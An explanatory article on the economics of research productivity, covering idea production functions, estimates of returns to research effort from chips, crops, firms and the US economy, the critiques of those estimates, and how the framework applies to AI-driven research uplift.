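# The elasticity of research progress: how more effort and more productive researchers change the speed of discovery

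## What the elasticity of research progress measures

The elasticity of research progress is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when the effort behind it rises by one percent. Economists developed the idea to explain why economies with many more scientists than before do not grow much faster, and AI companies now use it to judge how much their own tools help them. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its technical staff estimated that a new model had made them about four times as productive. In the same document, the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is consistent with the staff's estimate if the elasticity is low enough.

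*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In the simplest case, a power law Y = X^a, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every value of X. If a = 0.5, raising X by 1 percent raises Y by about 0.5 percent, doubling X multiplies Y by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and quadrupling X doubles Y. So if a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubles progress, the elasticity is below one half.

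For large changes, the elasticity must be used as an exponent. If the elasticity is 0.5 and X rises by 300 percent, to 4 times its old level, then Y rises to 4^0.5 = 2 times its old level. Multiplying 300 percent by 0.5 would wrongly give a 150 percent rise, or 2.5 times the old level. If the relationship is not a power law, the elasticity is the slope at one point on a curve with logarithmic axes, and that slope can change as X grows. An estimate from decades in which effort grew by a few percent a year may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a tenfold jump.

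### The idea production function

What makes research awkward to model is that each success changes the difficulty of the next one. Growth economists handle this with an idea production function, an equation for the rate of technical progress:

growth rate of A = I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology already reached. It may stand for crop yields, the number of transistors on a chip, or the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and machinery. In AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The growth rate of A is proportional, as in "2 percent a year". I is research effort, which includes all the inputs: people, equipment, computing power and, now, AI labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is the immediate elasticity, the percentage rise in the current rate of progress from one percent more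 effort. The exponent β (beta) is the difficulty parameter, which sets how fast further proportional progress gets harder as A rises. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts a constant in front of the right-hand side to fix the units, but it cancels out when one compares two rates of progress.

The equation came out of a dispute about whether having more scientists makes growth permanently faster. It does in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which Erdil and colleagues note is the special case of the equation where λ = 1 and β = 0. In that case, doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate of technology. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth.

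A later survey by the same economist, Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, has the equation in the form that most of the literature uses. It gives the number of new ideas per year, and not the growth rate:

new ideas per year = constant × (research labour)^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the first equation, with β = 1 − φ. The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries may make today's researchers more productive, which economists call standing on shoulders, or the easy discoveries may be made first, leaving harder ones, which they call the fishing-out effect. φ and β are easy to confuse. With φ = 0.5, each researcher produces more new ideas as knowledge accumulates, but β is also 0.5, so proportional progress still gets harder because the stock of ideas grows faster than each researcher's yearly addition to it.

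If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the new ideas at a given level of technology. Jones expects λ to be lower because people who work at the same time repeat one another's work or crowd into the same problems ("stepping on toes"). Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, add that a field which expands may have to hire less talented people. They suspect that both effects are large when effort doubles within a year and much smaller when it doubles slowly. If so, λ depends on how fast effort grows, and an estimate from slow historical growth could overstate the gains from a sudden expansion.

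The arithmetic below uses the round numbers λ = 0.5 and β = 1 for illustration. With β = 1, φ is zero, so a fixed amount of effort adds the same amount of technology every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

### Three quantities that share a name

People who speak of "the elasticity of research" may have any of three numbers in mind.

One elasticity is λ, which measures how research effort affects the speed of progress at today's level of technology. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort immediately makes progress 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as fast.

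Another is the long-run returns to research, r = λ/β. If effort is permanently one percent higher than it would have been, the level of technology will eventually be r percent higher. In the example, r is 0.5, the same as λ, but only because β is 1. If β were 2, extra effort would initially speed up research by just as much, but the eventual percentage gain in technology would be half as large.

Raising the measure of progress to a power also changes r but not λ. Suppose one analyst measures A and another measures its square. The second finds growth rates twice as high, the same λ, half the β and twice the r. A value of r therefore means little unless one knows how progress was measured. Erdil and colleagues suggest applying the equation to a measure that should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. For a benchmark score or an index of AI capabilities, it may not be obvious whether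 the raw score, its logarithm or its exponential fits that description.

The remaining quantity is the elasticity with respect to researchers' output alone, while equipment and computing power stay where they are. This is the one that matters when AI makes people more productive without giving them more machines to test their ideas on, and it is the one that Anthropic's estimate relies on. It has to be smaller than λ, because λ describes what happens when all the inputs rise together. To see by how much, suppose that effort combines the two kinds of input as

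I = (researchers' output)^0.6 × (equipment)^0.4

Doubling both doubles I. Doubling researchers' output alone multiplies I by 2^0.6, about 1.52, and the rate of progress by the square root of that, about 1.23. The elasticity is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The weight of 0.6 is again only illustrative, and keeping it fixed may overstate the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute, the computing power that AI companies use to test ideas, among the possible bottlenecks. If researchers cannot work around a shortage of it, the elasticity falls further as their output grows.

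### What a single doubling of effort does

Start with a field in which effort grows by 4 percent a year. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the push from rising effort exactly offsets the drag from rising difficulty, and that requires

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of technology

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology grows by 2 percent a year. (Rearranged, the same condition makes r the ratio of technology's growth rate to effort's growth rate, which is why economists can get a rough value of r from two historical trends.)

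If effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing by 4 percent a year from that higher level, technology's growth rate jumps from 2 percent to 2.83 percent. As technology moves ahead of its old path, each further percent of improvement becomes harder to achieve. Once technology reaches 1.41 times its old path, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and growth is back at 2 percent with the 41 percent lead intact.

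| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of technology | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.63% | 1.08 |
| 35 | 2.34% | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.08% | 1.36 |
| Eventually | 2.00% | 1.41 |

A country that moves a larger share of its workforce into research ends up richer than it would have been, but then grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Jones derives the general result that, on a steady path, the stock of ideas varies with research labour raised to the power λ/(1 − φ), which is r.

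In the table, technology takes 35 years to gain half of its final lead. This time depends on how fast the field is growing. If effort were doubling every year before the extra push, with the same λ and β, technology would gain half of the lead within two years. A one-off boost to a slow field can therefore look like a permanent change for a researcher's whole career, while the same boost in a field growing as fast as AI would fade within a few years.

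To sustain the faster pace permanently, effort must grow faster as well as start from a higher level. Technology that grows by 2.83 percent a year also gets harder to improve 1.41 times as quickly as before, so after the initial doubling, effort has to keep growing by 5.66 percent a year instead of 4 percent. In general, a permanently faster rate of progress requires the growth rate of effort to rise in the same proportion. On this view, even a steady rate of progress requires growing effort. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity is falling in almost every field they examine, and they estimate that the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years just to keep economic growth steady.

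The conclusion depends on β being greater than zero. In Romer's case, where β = 0, one doubling of effort raises the growth rate permanently. When β is greater than zero, an AI tool that doubles a laboratory's research effort and then stops improving speeds up progress only temporarily, though the laboratory stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the tool instead adds more to effort each year than it did the year before, it raises the growth rate of effort, and progress can stay faster for as long as that continues.

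### Faster people and more people

"Four times as productive" can describe different kinds of gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on Anthropic's figure by the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes two of them with a thought experiment. Suppose a company loses its AI tools and is offered one of two replacements. The first is to have the same staff work X times faster at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The serial labour gain is the X at which managers would find this exactly as good as having the AI. The second is to have X times as many staff, with the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company. The parallel labour gain is the X at which managers would find this second offer exactly as good as having the AI.

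A parallel gain speeds up research much less than a serial gain of the same size, partly because more people and machines duplicate more work. In the model of duplication, doubling their number multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, which is 1.41 in the example. Doubling the speed of everyone and everything makes progress exactly twice as fast whatever the value of λ, because the same teams make the same discoveries and the same redundant efforts, in the same order, in half the time. To match that by expanding, the company in the example would need four times as many people and machines.

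AI assistance usually speeds up people and leaves the experiments running at their old pace, so one has to ask what has doubled as well as how. With the same illustrative numbers, a "doubling" can mean any of the following:

| | Researchers only | Researchers and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.23 times the progress | 1.41 times |
| Twice as fast | 1.52 times | 2 times |

Redwood Research uses a formula of this kind for progress in AI algorithms, with an exponent of 0.55 for serial labour and 0.45 for experimental compute. The two add up to 1 because Redwood assumes that speeding up both by some factor speeds up research by the same factor. The exponents are judgements rather than measurements, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The 0.55 can differ from an estimate of λ based on headcounts or budgets without either being wrong, because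 they are different quantities.

AI tools probably both speed up researchers and have an effect like adding more of them. An assistant that finds a bug in a minute instead of an afternoon makes its user faster. A few hundred AI agents that try variations on an idea overnight are more like extra staff, who also duplicate some of each other's work.

### From individual uplift to a progress multiplier

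Individual uplift is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's output, and the progress multiplier is the factor by which the overall rate of progress rises. Calculating the multiplier from the uplift starts with the value of what the researcher produces, not the time saved on single tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in a survey of AI use that measures of speed probably run higher than measures of value, partly because people take on extra tasks just because AI does them quickly. The estimate must also account for the parts of the job that AI barely touches. In a note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) asks how much more research value comes from eight times as much code, when code is only one of the things that research needs. The resulting gain may be serial, parallel or some of each, and the same factor speeds up research by different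 amounts depending on which it is. Raising the gain to the power of the matching elasticity, with equipment and computing power held at the amounts actually available, gives the speed-up in research. If part of the field's progress comes from somewhere else, as when AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power, the speed-up applies only to the part that research accounts for. The result is the current progress multiplier, which can be compared with the observed pace of progress. How long the multiplier lasts depends on β and on whether the uplift keeps growing.

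## Estimating long-run returns to research from growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r, the long-run returns to research, is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If technology improves by 2 percent a year while effort grows by 4 percent a year, r is 0.5. The method requires only these two growth rates, so economists can use it even in fields with little data. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as technology and as effort.

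### Why the ratio gives r

Taking logarithms of the idea production function turns it into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ × log I − β × log A

If technology grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side stays the same from year to year, so the effort term and the difficulty term must rise by equal amounts. This is the balance between rising effort and rising difficulty described earlier, and rearranging it gives

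r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

If technology and research effort both grow steadily, one can also calculate r by counting how many times technology doubles for each doubling of effort.

The ratio does not determine λ or β separately. If a field's effort grows by 4 percent and its technology by 2 percent, λ = 0.5 and β = 1 fit as well as λ = 1 and β = 2. A sudden doubling of effort would immediately raise the speed of research by 41 percent in the first case and double it in the second, but the eventual gain in technology would be the same.

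The method can give badly wrong estimates of r when growth is not steady. In the earlier example, λ = 0.5, β = 1 and the true r is 0.5, and effort doubles overnight before going back to growing by 4 percent a year. Over the next ten years, technology grows by about 2.7 percent a year. An analyst whose data start the day after the doubling would divide 2.7 by 4 and estimate r at 0.68. If the data start the day before, the growth in effort includes the doubling, and the estimate is 0.25.

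Erdil and colleagues work out the general case by solving the equation for the level of technology:

A(end)^β − A(start)^β = constant × the sum of I^λ over all the years between

Today's technology therefore depends on all the effort since the start. When effort has been rising and λ is large, recent years dominate the sum, so technology closely follows current effort and the ratio is close to the true r. When λ is small, older effort still matters, and the ratio can be a poor estimate of r.

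Delays between research and results cause a similar problem when the growth rate of effort changes. Suppose discoveries take ten years to show up in the data. If effort has recently started growing much faster, the analyst is comparing today's progress with research that has not yet produced results, and the estimate of r is too low. The delay causes no bias if effort has grown at the same rate throughout, because effort was growing just as fast ten years ago.

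### Measuring effort across the economy

Bloom and colleagues provide the standard historical estimates. They measure effort by dividing a field's research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers, for which they use men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers the whole budget could have hired, including the part spent on equipment and materials. This adjustment matters because wages rise with technology, so a laboratory whose budget and salaries both double has not increased its effort.

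For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It measures spending by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort on this measure has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth did not rise with it, and was slower in recent decades than before.

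"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, and finds that it fell by a factor of 41. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for the remaining factor of less than 2.

To get β from this decline, they assume that λ is 1. Research productivity is then proportional to A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. If growth is steady, 1/β equals the simple ratio of growth rates. Erdil and colleagues advise against this variant, though for the US economy the choice makes little difference. Bloom and colleagues' 2017 working paper gives a β of 3.4, or an r of about 0.29, and the published 2020 version gives a β of about 3.1, or an r of 0.32. Dividing average TFP growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41 percent) by average growth in effort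 (5.15 percent) gives an r of 0.27.

The working paper's estimates for the other cases vary far more. In the table, r is 1/β. For each crop, the first figure covers only seed research, and the second adds research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

| Case | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | 23× | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
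| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18× | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23× / 5.3× | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23× / 7.3× | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11× / 1.7× | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.40 / none |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6.1× / 2.0× | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Firms, by sales, three decades | 3.8× | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
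| Firms, by employment, three decades | 4.0× | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Bloom and colleagues examined the narrow cases to answer a defence of Romer's model. Several economists had argued that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so research per product might stay constant even as total research rises. Each product's researchers could then be no less productive than before. Bloom and colleagues found that research per product had also risen in every case they examined. Research productivity fell in every case except cotton, where it did not fall on the wider measure of research.

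The firm data cover publicly traded US companies, with growth in sales, employment or market value used as a proxy for ideas. A firm can grow for many reasons other than its own research, and the main sample excludes any decade in which the firm shrank. Including the low-growth cases, with growth set to at least 1 percent a year, lowers the fall in research productivity over three decades from a factor of 9.2 to 7.9. Bloom and colleagues later added US census data on manufacturing firms. Research productivity in these data fell by 7.8 percent a year, or by 6 percent when they measured research effort by counting scientists instead of dividing spending by wages.

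### The chip case by hand

Chips have by far the highest r in the table, and one can check it on paper. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014. That makes 21.5 doublings in 43 years. Over the same period Bloom and colleagues find that effort rose 18-fold, and since 2^4.17 = 18, effort doubled 4.17 times, or about once every ten years. Dividing 21.5 by 4.17 gives an r of about 5.2. (The 5 in the table comes from rounding β to 0.2.)

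Bloom and colleagues describe the same history as an 18-fold fall in research productivity, because it took 18 times as many researchers to keep the doubling time unchanged. This fall is consistent with the field's large returns to effort, because in any field that grows steadily, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises. A steep fall may only mean that the field has been hiring quickly. Bloom and colleagues think this happened with chips, where so many industries wanted better computers that it was worth expanding research even as each researcher achieved less.

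β measures how quickly problems get harder as technology improves. Each time technology doubles, the effort needed to maintain the same growth rate rises by a factor of 2^β. For chips that factor is about 1.15, so each doubling of density took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, with β at 3.4, the factor is about 10.6. Chip research got harder, but very slowly relative to the progress it made, so "ideas are getting harder to find" is true even of a field with high returns to extra effort.

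An r of 5 is also less dramatic than it sounds. If the chip industry had permanently doubled its effort, its chips would eventually have had about 36 times as many transistors as they otherwise would, a lead of about ten years at the industry's normal pace of 41 percent a year. If the whole economy permanently doubled its research effort, TFP would eventually be about 22 percent higher, a lead of about 13 years at the normal pace of about 1.5 percent a year. The leads are similar, and the returns look so different because chips normally improve much faster than TFP.

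The estimate of r also depends on the unit used to measure progress. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness grew only with the square root of the transistor count, the same data would give an r of 2.6.

### Disputes over what counts as progress

In their critique of this work, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out that the 18-fold decline depends on treating an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, they calculate that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. By the end of that period, chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster, with only 18 times the researchers.

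The economist Brad DeLong made a similar complaint in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, while the number of researchers had risen 25-fold. He did not find it surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density should take 25 times as many people as the first doubling did. He thought exponential models were not the right default just because they are easy to write down.

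Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that ideas have no natural unit, that their definition is a convenience, and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century, and they want to know what it takes to sustain that growth.

The two descriptions of the chip record are consistent. With β at 0.2, the exponent φ in the other form of the equation is 0.8, so each researcher adds far more transistors a year than before, but a smaller percentage of a much larger total. DeLong and Guzey have a good case against the popular version of the claim, in which inventors are running out of things to invent. Their argument doesn't change the estimate of r, because r relates the transistor count to effort and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined.

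The choice of unit is a bigger problem in medicine. US life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, so Bloom and colleagues measure progress against a disease in years of life saved, not as a percentage. They measure effort by counting either all scientific publications or only those that report clinical trials. For cancer, publications rose 3.5-fold between 1975 and 2006, while research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. Publications reporting clinical trials rose 14-fold, and by that measure productivity fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease, productivity fell between 1968 and 2011 by a factor of 5.3 using all publications and 25 using only those that report trials.

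Guzey and colleagues object that the change of unit is arbitrary, since crop yields also grew by roughly constant amounts and Bloom and colleagues still treated them as exponential. They add that the last years of a long life may be the hardest to extend. If each extra year takes a growing number of ideas, medical research productivity rose by a factor of 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues answered that linear progress strengthens their case, because if adding a constant amount each year takes exponentially growing effort, exponential growth is even harder. This is a fair defence of their main claim, but it does not give a value of r for medicine. Bloom and colleagues do not calculate a β for medicine because the answer would depend on the units.

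Medical research productivity has not declined steadily either. For cancer, it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. By 2006, each published trial was associated with just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985. A ratio of growth rates over the whole period would average the field's early years, when productivity was rising, with its later years, when it was falling. Research productivity for new drugs, measured as approvals per unit of effort, fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007 but then partly recovered, so the fall from 1970 to 2014 was 5-fold.

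TFP draws the harshest criticism. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, according to Guzey and colleagues, while the number of transistors on a leading chip grew from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and Americans gained 2.6 years of life expectancy. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. TFP responds to much besides invention, including recessions and how well an economy allocates its workers and capital. It also leaves out most of the value of free products. Wikipedia may have lowered measured output, because it replaced paid encyclopedias.

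Estimates of TFP can also differ greatly for the same country. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates for China between 1978 and 2004. One shows TFP growing by 3.6 percent a year, while the other, which starts from a higher estimate of Chinese output in 1978, shows almost no growth. The first implies a substantial r, and the second implies an r close to zero.

Bloom and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that measurement error would have to be implausibly large to reverse their conclusion. Effort in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have been constant, the true growth rate of technology would have had to double just as often, and nobody believes that it did. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but much weaker evidence about the size of r. If statisticians had missed half of technical progress in every decade, so that true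 growth was 3 percent a year instead of 1.5, research productivity would still have fallen steeply, but r would be twice as high.

Guzey and colleagues also note that US TFP since 1950 looks more like a straight line than an exponential. If so, its percentage growth rate has been falling while research effort kept growing, so the ratio depends on which decades the analyst picks.

Patents are another common measure of progress, but Erdil and colleagues observe that a change in patent law can raise or lower the number of patents without any change in what researchers discover.

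### Disputes over what counts as effort

The estimate for chips depends heavily on which research it includes. The 18-fold rise covers the relevant spending of about 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. A narrower measure by Bloom and colleagues weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. On that measure, effort rose only 8-fold, which raises r to about 7. On a broader measure, effort rose 26-fold and r is 4.6. For Intel alone, effort rose 347-fold and r is 2.6.

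The blog Nintil takes the Intel figure as a hint that some companies may have become worse at research, even if ideas have not become harder to find. The data cannot separate the two explanations, because research productivity is the growth left over after accounting for effort. But Intel is a poor guide to the industry. It had only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its effort was bound to grow much faster than other firms'.

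Guzey and colleagues start from the 8-fold figure and try to explain away the rest of the increase. Semiconductors now go into solar cells and sensors as well as processors, so perhaps only half of the remaining research aims at denser chips, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the best engineers have since left for software, the typical chip researcher might produce a quarter as many ideas as before, and effective effort would not have grown. If large old companies also make their researchers half as effective, effective effort would have halved.

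They present this as a hypothetical exercise and say they find constant effort implausible. Bloom and colleagues reply that their critics would have to believe that the effective number of chip researchers worldwide was no higher in 2005 than in 1975. Even so, the exercise shows how sensitive the estimate is to these adjustments. Stopping at the second step, with a 4-fold rise in effort, gives an r of about 11. The last step, about ageing companies, does not belong with the others, because a firm that wastes its researchers' time gets less from its effort, and an estimate of what extra research will achieve in real organisations should include that loss.

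The adjustment for talent applies to every case in the table. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method already allows for it, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to measured effort. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay reflects ability so closely. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computer while he was an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, earned about $25,000 a year there, only 22 percent more than the average man with a degree. Erdil and colleagues make a similar point, citing Ekerdt and Wu (2023), that dividing research spending by average wages may not be enough when the newest recruits are less productive than the average researcher. If this is right, true effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, some of the decline in research productivity comes from less able people becoming researchers, and r is higher than the table suggests.

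The wage series has a related flaw. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate earnings would then rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of constant ability. In that case, dividing research spending by graduate earnings overstates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduate earnings.

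Research in other fields raises the opposite worry, that the estimate of r is too high. Advances in materials science, for example, can improve chips without appearing in any chip company's budget. Bloom and colleagues point out that such help would have raised measured research productivity, so it cannot explain the decline unless it shrank over the period. But if it grew faster than the industry's own research, some of the progress counted in the ratio came from elsewhere, and doubling chip companies' budgets alone would achieve less than an r of 5 implies. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because they could not measure all the relevant research effort, from electric generators to LEDs.

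Even with perfect data, we could not infer r for the economy from r for a narrow field, because progress in one line of work may slow while new lines open up, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Guzey and colleagues conclude from this that the case studies cannot show whether ideas in general are getting harder to find, and that the answer depends entirely on TFP, the measure they trust least. The limitation matters less for someone interested in a single field, as long as the field's future boundaries match those in the data.

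### Statistical estimates

A ratio of two growth rates has no margin of error. To get one, Erdil and colleagues compare three more elaborate methods:

- Linear regression uses the logarithmic form of the equation and finds the λ and β that best fit the year-to-year data. It requires technology to rise in every period, because the logarithm of a zero or negative growth rate does not exist. That rules it out for US TFP, which fell between 1976 and 1983.
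- Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the equation and looks for the parameters that make the observed history most probable. It can handle years in which technology falls, but the answer depends on what kind of shocks the analyst assumes.
- Bayesian estimation starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as the data allow. It works even when there are fewer data points than unknowns, though the answer then owes a great deal to the starting range.

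Maximum likelihood estimation on Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy from 1948 to 2014 gives an r of 0.245, close to the simple ratio. The separate estimates of λ and β are much less certain than the estimate of r. The best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and that of β is 5.4, with a standard error of about 2.5.

Technology and effort both rose fairly smoothly over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.974 between their logarithms. We can therefore estimate the ratio λ/β from the data but learn hardly anything about λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of data carry about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would.

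To test how much chance could affect the results, they refitted the model to 100 bootstrap samples, artificial data sets that mimic the random variation in the real one. In six samples λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Among the other 94, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. Assuming that research effort helps at all, the estimated range for r in the US economy is about 0.14 to 0.36. This range accounts only for chance, not for the disputes about TFP, wages and talent.

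The results depend heavily on this assumption, however. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13). They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of effort influences TFP at all, and that anyone who believes it does must have other reasons. They think this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' complaints about the choice of inputs. Their result does not show that λ is small, though. Smooth upward trends in effort and TFP would look much the same whether or not research drove growth, so estimating λ separately requires data in which effort changes for some outside reason.

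These problems are more severe for software. Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish as a test case, an open-source chess program that volunteers and developers have updated frequently since 2013. They define technology as software efficiency, meaning how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. To measure it, they convert gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into equivalent savings in computing, with a gain of about 100 points equivalent to doubling the computing power. Efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. A model that allows only for small, symmetrical shocks could therefore give biased estimates, so Erdil and colleagues model Stockfish with random processes that include sudden jumps. For several other kinds of software, they use Bayesian methods because they have so few data points.

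The effort behind a chess program is also hard to count, because one could include only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who does research on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower estimate of r for the same progress.

In machine learning, efficiency itself is also hard to measure. Some researchers track how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score on one benchmark. Others fit a model to many systems and estimate a single average rate of improvement. Erdil and colleagues find neither method fully satisfactory, because one innovation may save far more computing in large systems than in small ones, or help with one task and not another.

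They also warn that counting researchers leaves out the growing computing power used in experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency and the number of researchers both double every year, while experimental compute quadruples. If only people are counted, r is 1. If people and computing power contribute equally to effort, then effort grows 2.83-fold a year, or by one and a half doublings, and r is 0.67. Models of runaway AI progress depend on whether r is above or below 1, so leaving out one input can reverse the forecast.

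## Estimating how far extra effort speeds up research at once

The initial speedup from a sudden rise in effort depends on λ, which the ratio of growth rates does not determine. Suppose technology grows by 1.5 percent a year, r is 0.25, and effort doubles overnight. Technology will end up 19 percent above its old path whatever λ is. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.8, progress speeds up by only 15 percent at first, and technology takes almost 60 years to gain half of that lead. If λ is 1 and β is 4, the pace of progress doubles at once, and technology gains half of the lead in about ten years. λ therefore matters more than r for estimating the effect of a sudden jump in effort over the next few years.

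The idea production function has three unknowns: λ, β and the constant. Erdil and colleagues calculate that an analyst needs at least three periods of data, and a fourth to allow for random noise. In practice, they often cannot rule out a λ of zero even with much more data. Many economists instead use data on many firms or countries, whose research budgets differ and change at different times.

### Reading a regression coefficient

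The usual regression is the idea production function in logarithms, with patents standing in for new ideas:

log(new patents) = constant + λ × log(research effort) + φ × log(stock of earlier ideas) + other influences

Studies of productivity use the earlier version, which has the growth rate of technology on the left. The coefficient on effort is λ in both versions. The "other influences" often include a separate constant for each firm or country, which removes lasting differences such as one industry's habit of patenting everything it can.

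Suppose the coefficient on effort is 0.3. If two firms are alike except that one does 10 percent more research, the regression predicts that the firm doing more will get 2.9 percent more patents, because 1.1^0.3 is about 1.029. Its patents per unit of effort will be about 6 percent lower. Doubling effort multiplies patents by 1.23, and doubling patents takes a tenfold rise in effort. The last figure is less reliable than the others because it assumes that the coefficient stays the same over a far larger change than most firms ever make.

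### Estimates from firms and countries

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) collects older estimates by Pakes and Griliches; Hall, Griliches and Hausman; Kortum; Porter and Stern; Gong, Greiner and Semmler; and Abdih and Joutz. The last column of the table below converts each estimate into the effect of doubling effort.

| Study | Data | Estimate of λ | Pace of discovery after doubling effort |
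|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches (1984) | United States | 0.56 | 1.47× |
| Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1988) | United States | 0.16–0.34 | 1.12–1.27× |
| Kortum (1992, 1993) | United States | 0.12–0.30 | 1.09–1.23× |
| Porter and Stern (2000) | OECD countries | 0.20–0.85 | 1.15–1.80× |
| Gong, Greiner and Semmler (2004) | United States and Germany | 0.10–0.48 | 1.07–1.39× |
| Abdih and Joutz (2006) | International | 0.21 | 1.16× |

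Besiroglu and colleagues treat these as elasticities with respect to research labour and use 0.4 in their illustrations. But not all the studies measure labour alone. Porter and Stern count researchers, for example, while Pakes and Griliches use firms' research spending, which also pays for equipment.

Estimates of λ also depend heavily on the choice of control variables. Porter and Stern get 0.20 to 0.36 when they allow for knowledge that spreads between countries through geography, language and trade, and 0.30 to 0.85 when they treat international spillovers differently. Some of this instability probably comes from φ, the effect of past ideas, which the regression has to estimate at the same time. Among the studies that report φ, it ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. The top value would make β negative, which means research would speed up without any more researchers. If a regression attributes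 too much of the growth in patents to past ideas, it attributes too little to effort and underestimates λ.

*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) reports a meta-regression, in which each data point is an estimate from an earlier study. The average λ is about 0.2. At that value, doubling effort speeds up discovery by 15 percent, increasing effort tenfold speeds it up by 58 percent, and doubling the pace takes 32 times the effort. The paper also reports some evidence of publication bias, which usually inflates an average because journals prefer clear positive results.

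Estimates of λ tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour, include links between countries, or use population to represent the pool of knowledge. They are also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on changes in effort that have an outside cause. They tend to be lower in studies that cover only rich countries or use population to measure research effort. An average over such different studies is a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar field, but it is not a universal value.

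A companion study, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), puts the average φ slightly below one. Together with the λ of 0.2, this would mean that extra effort does little at first but that its effects last a long time, because β is small.

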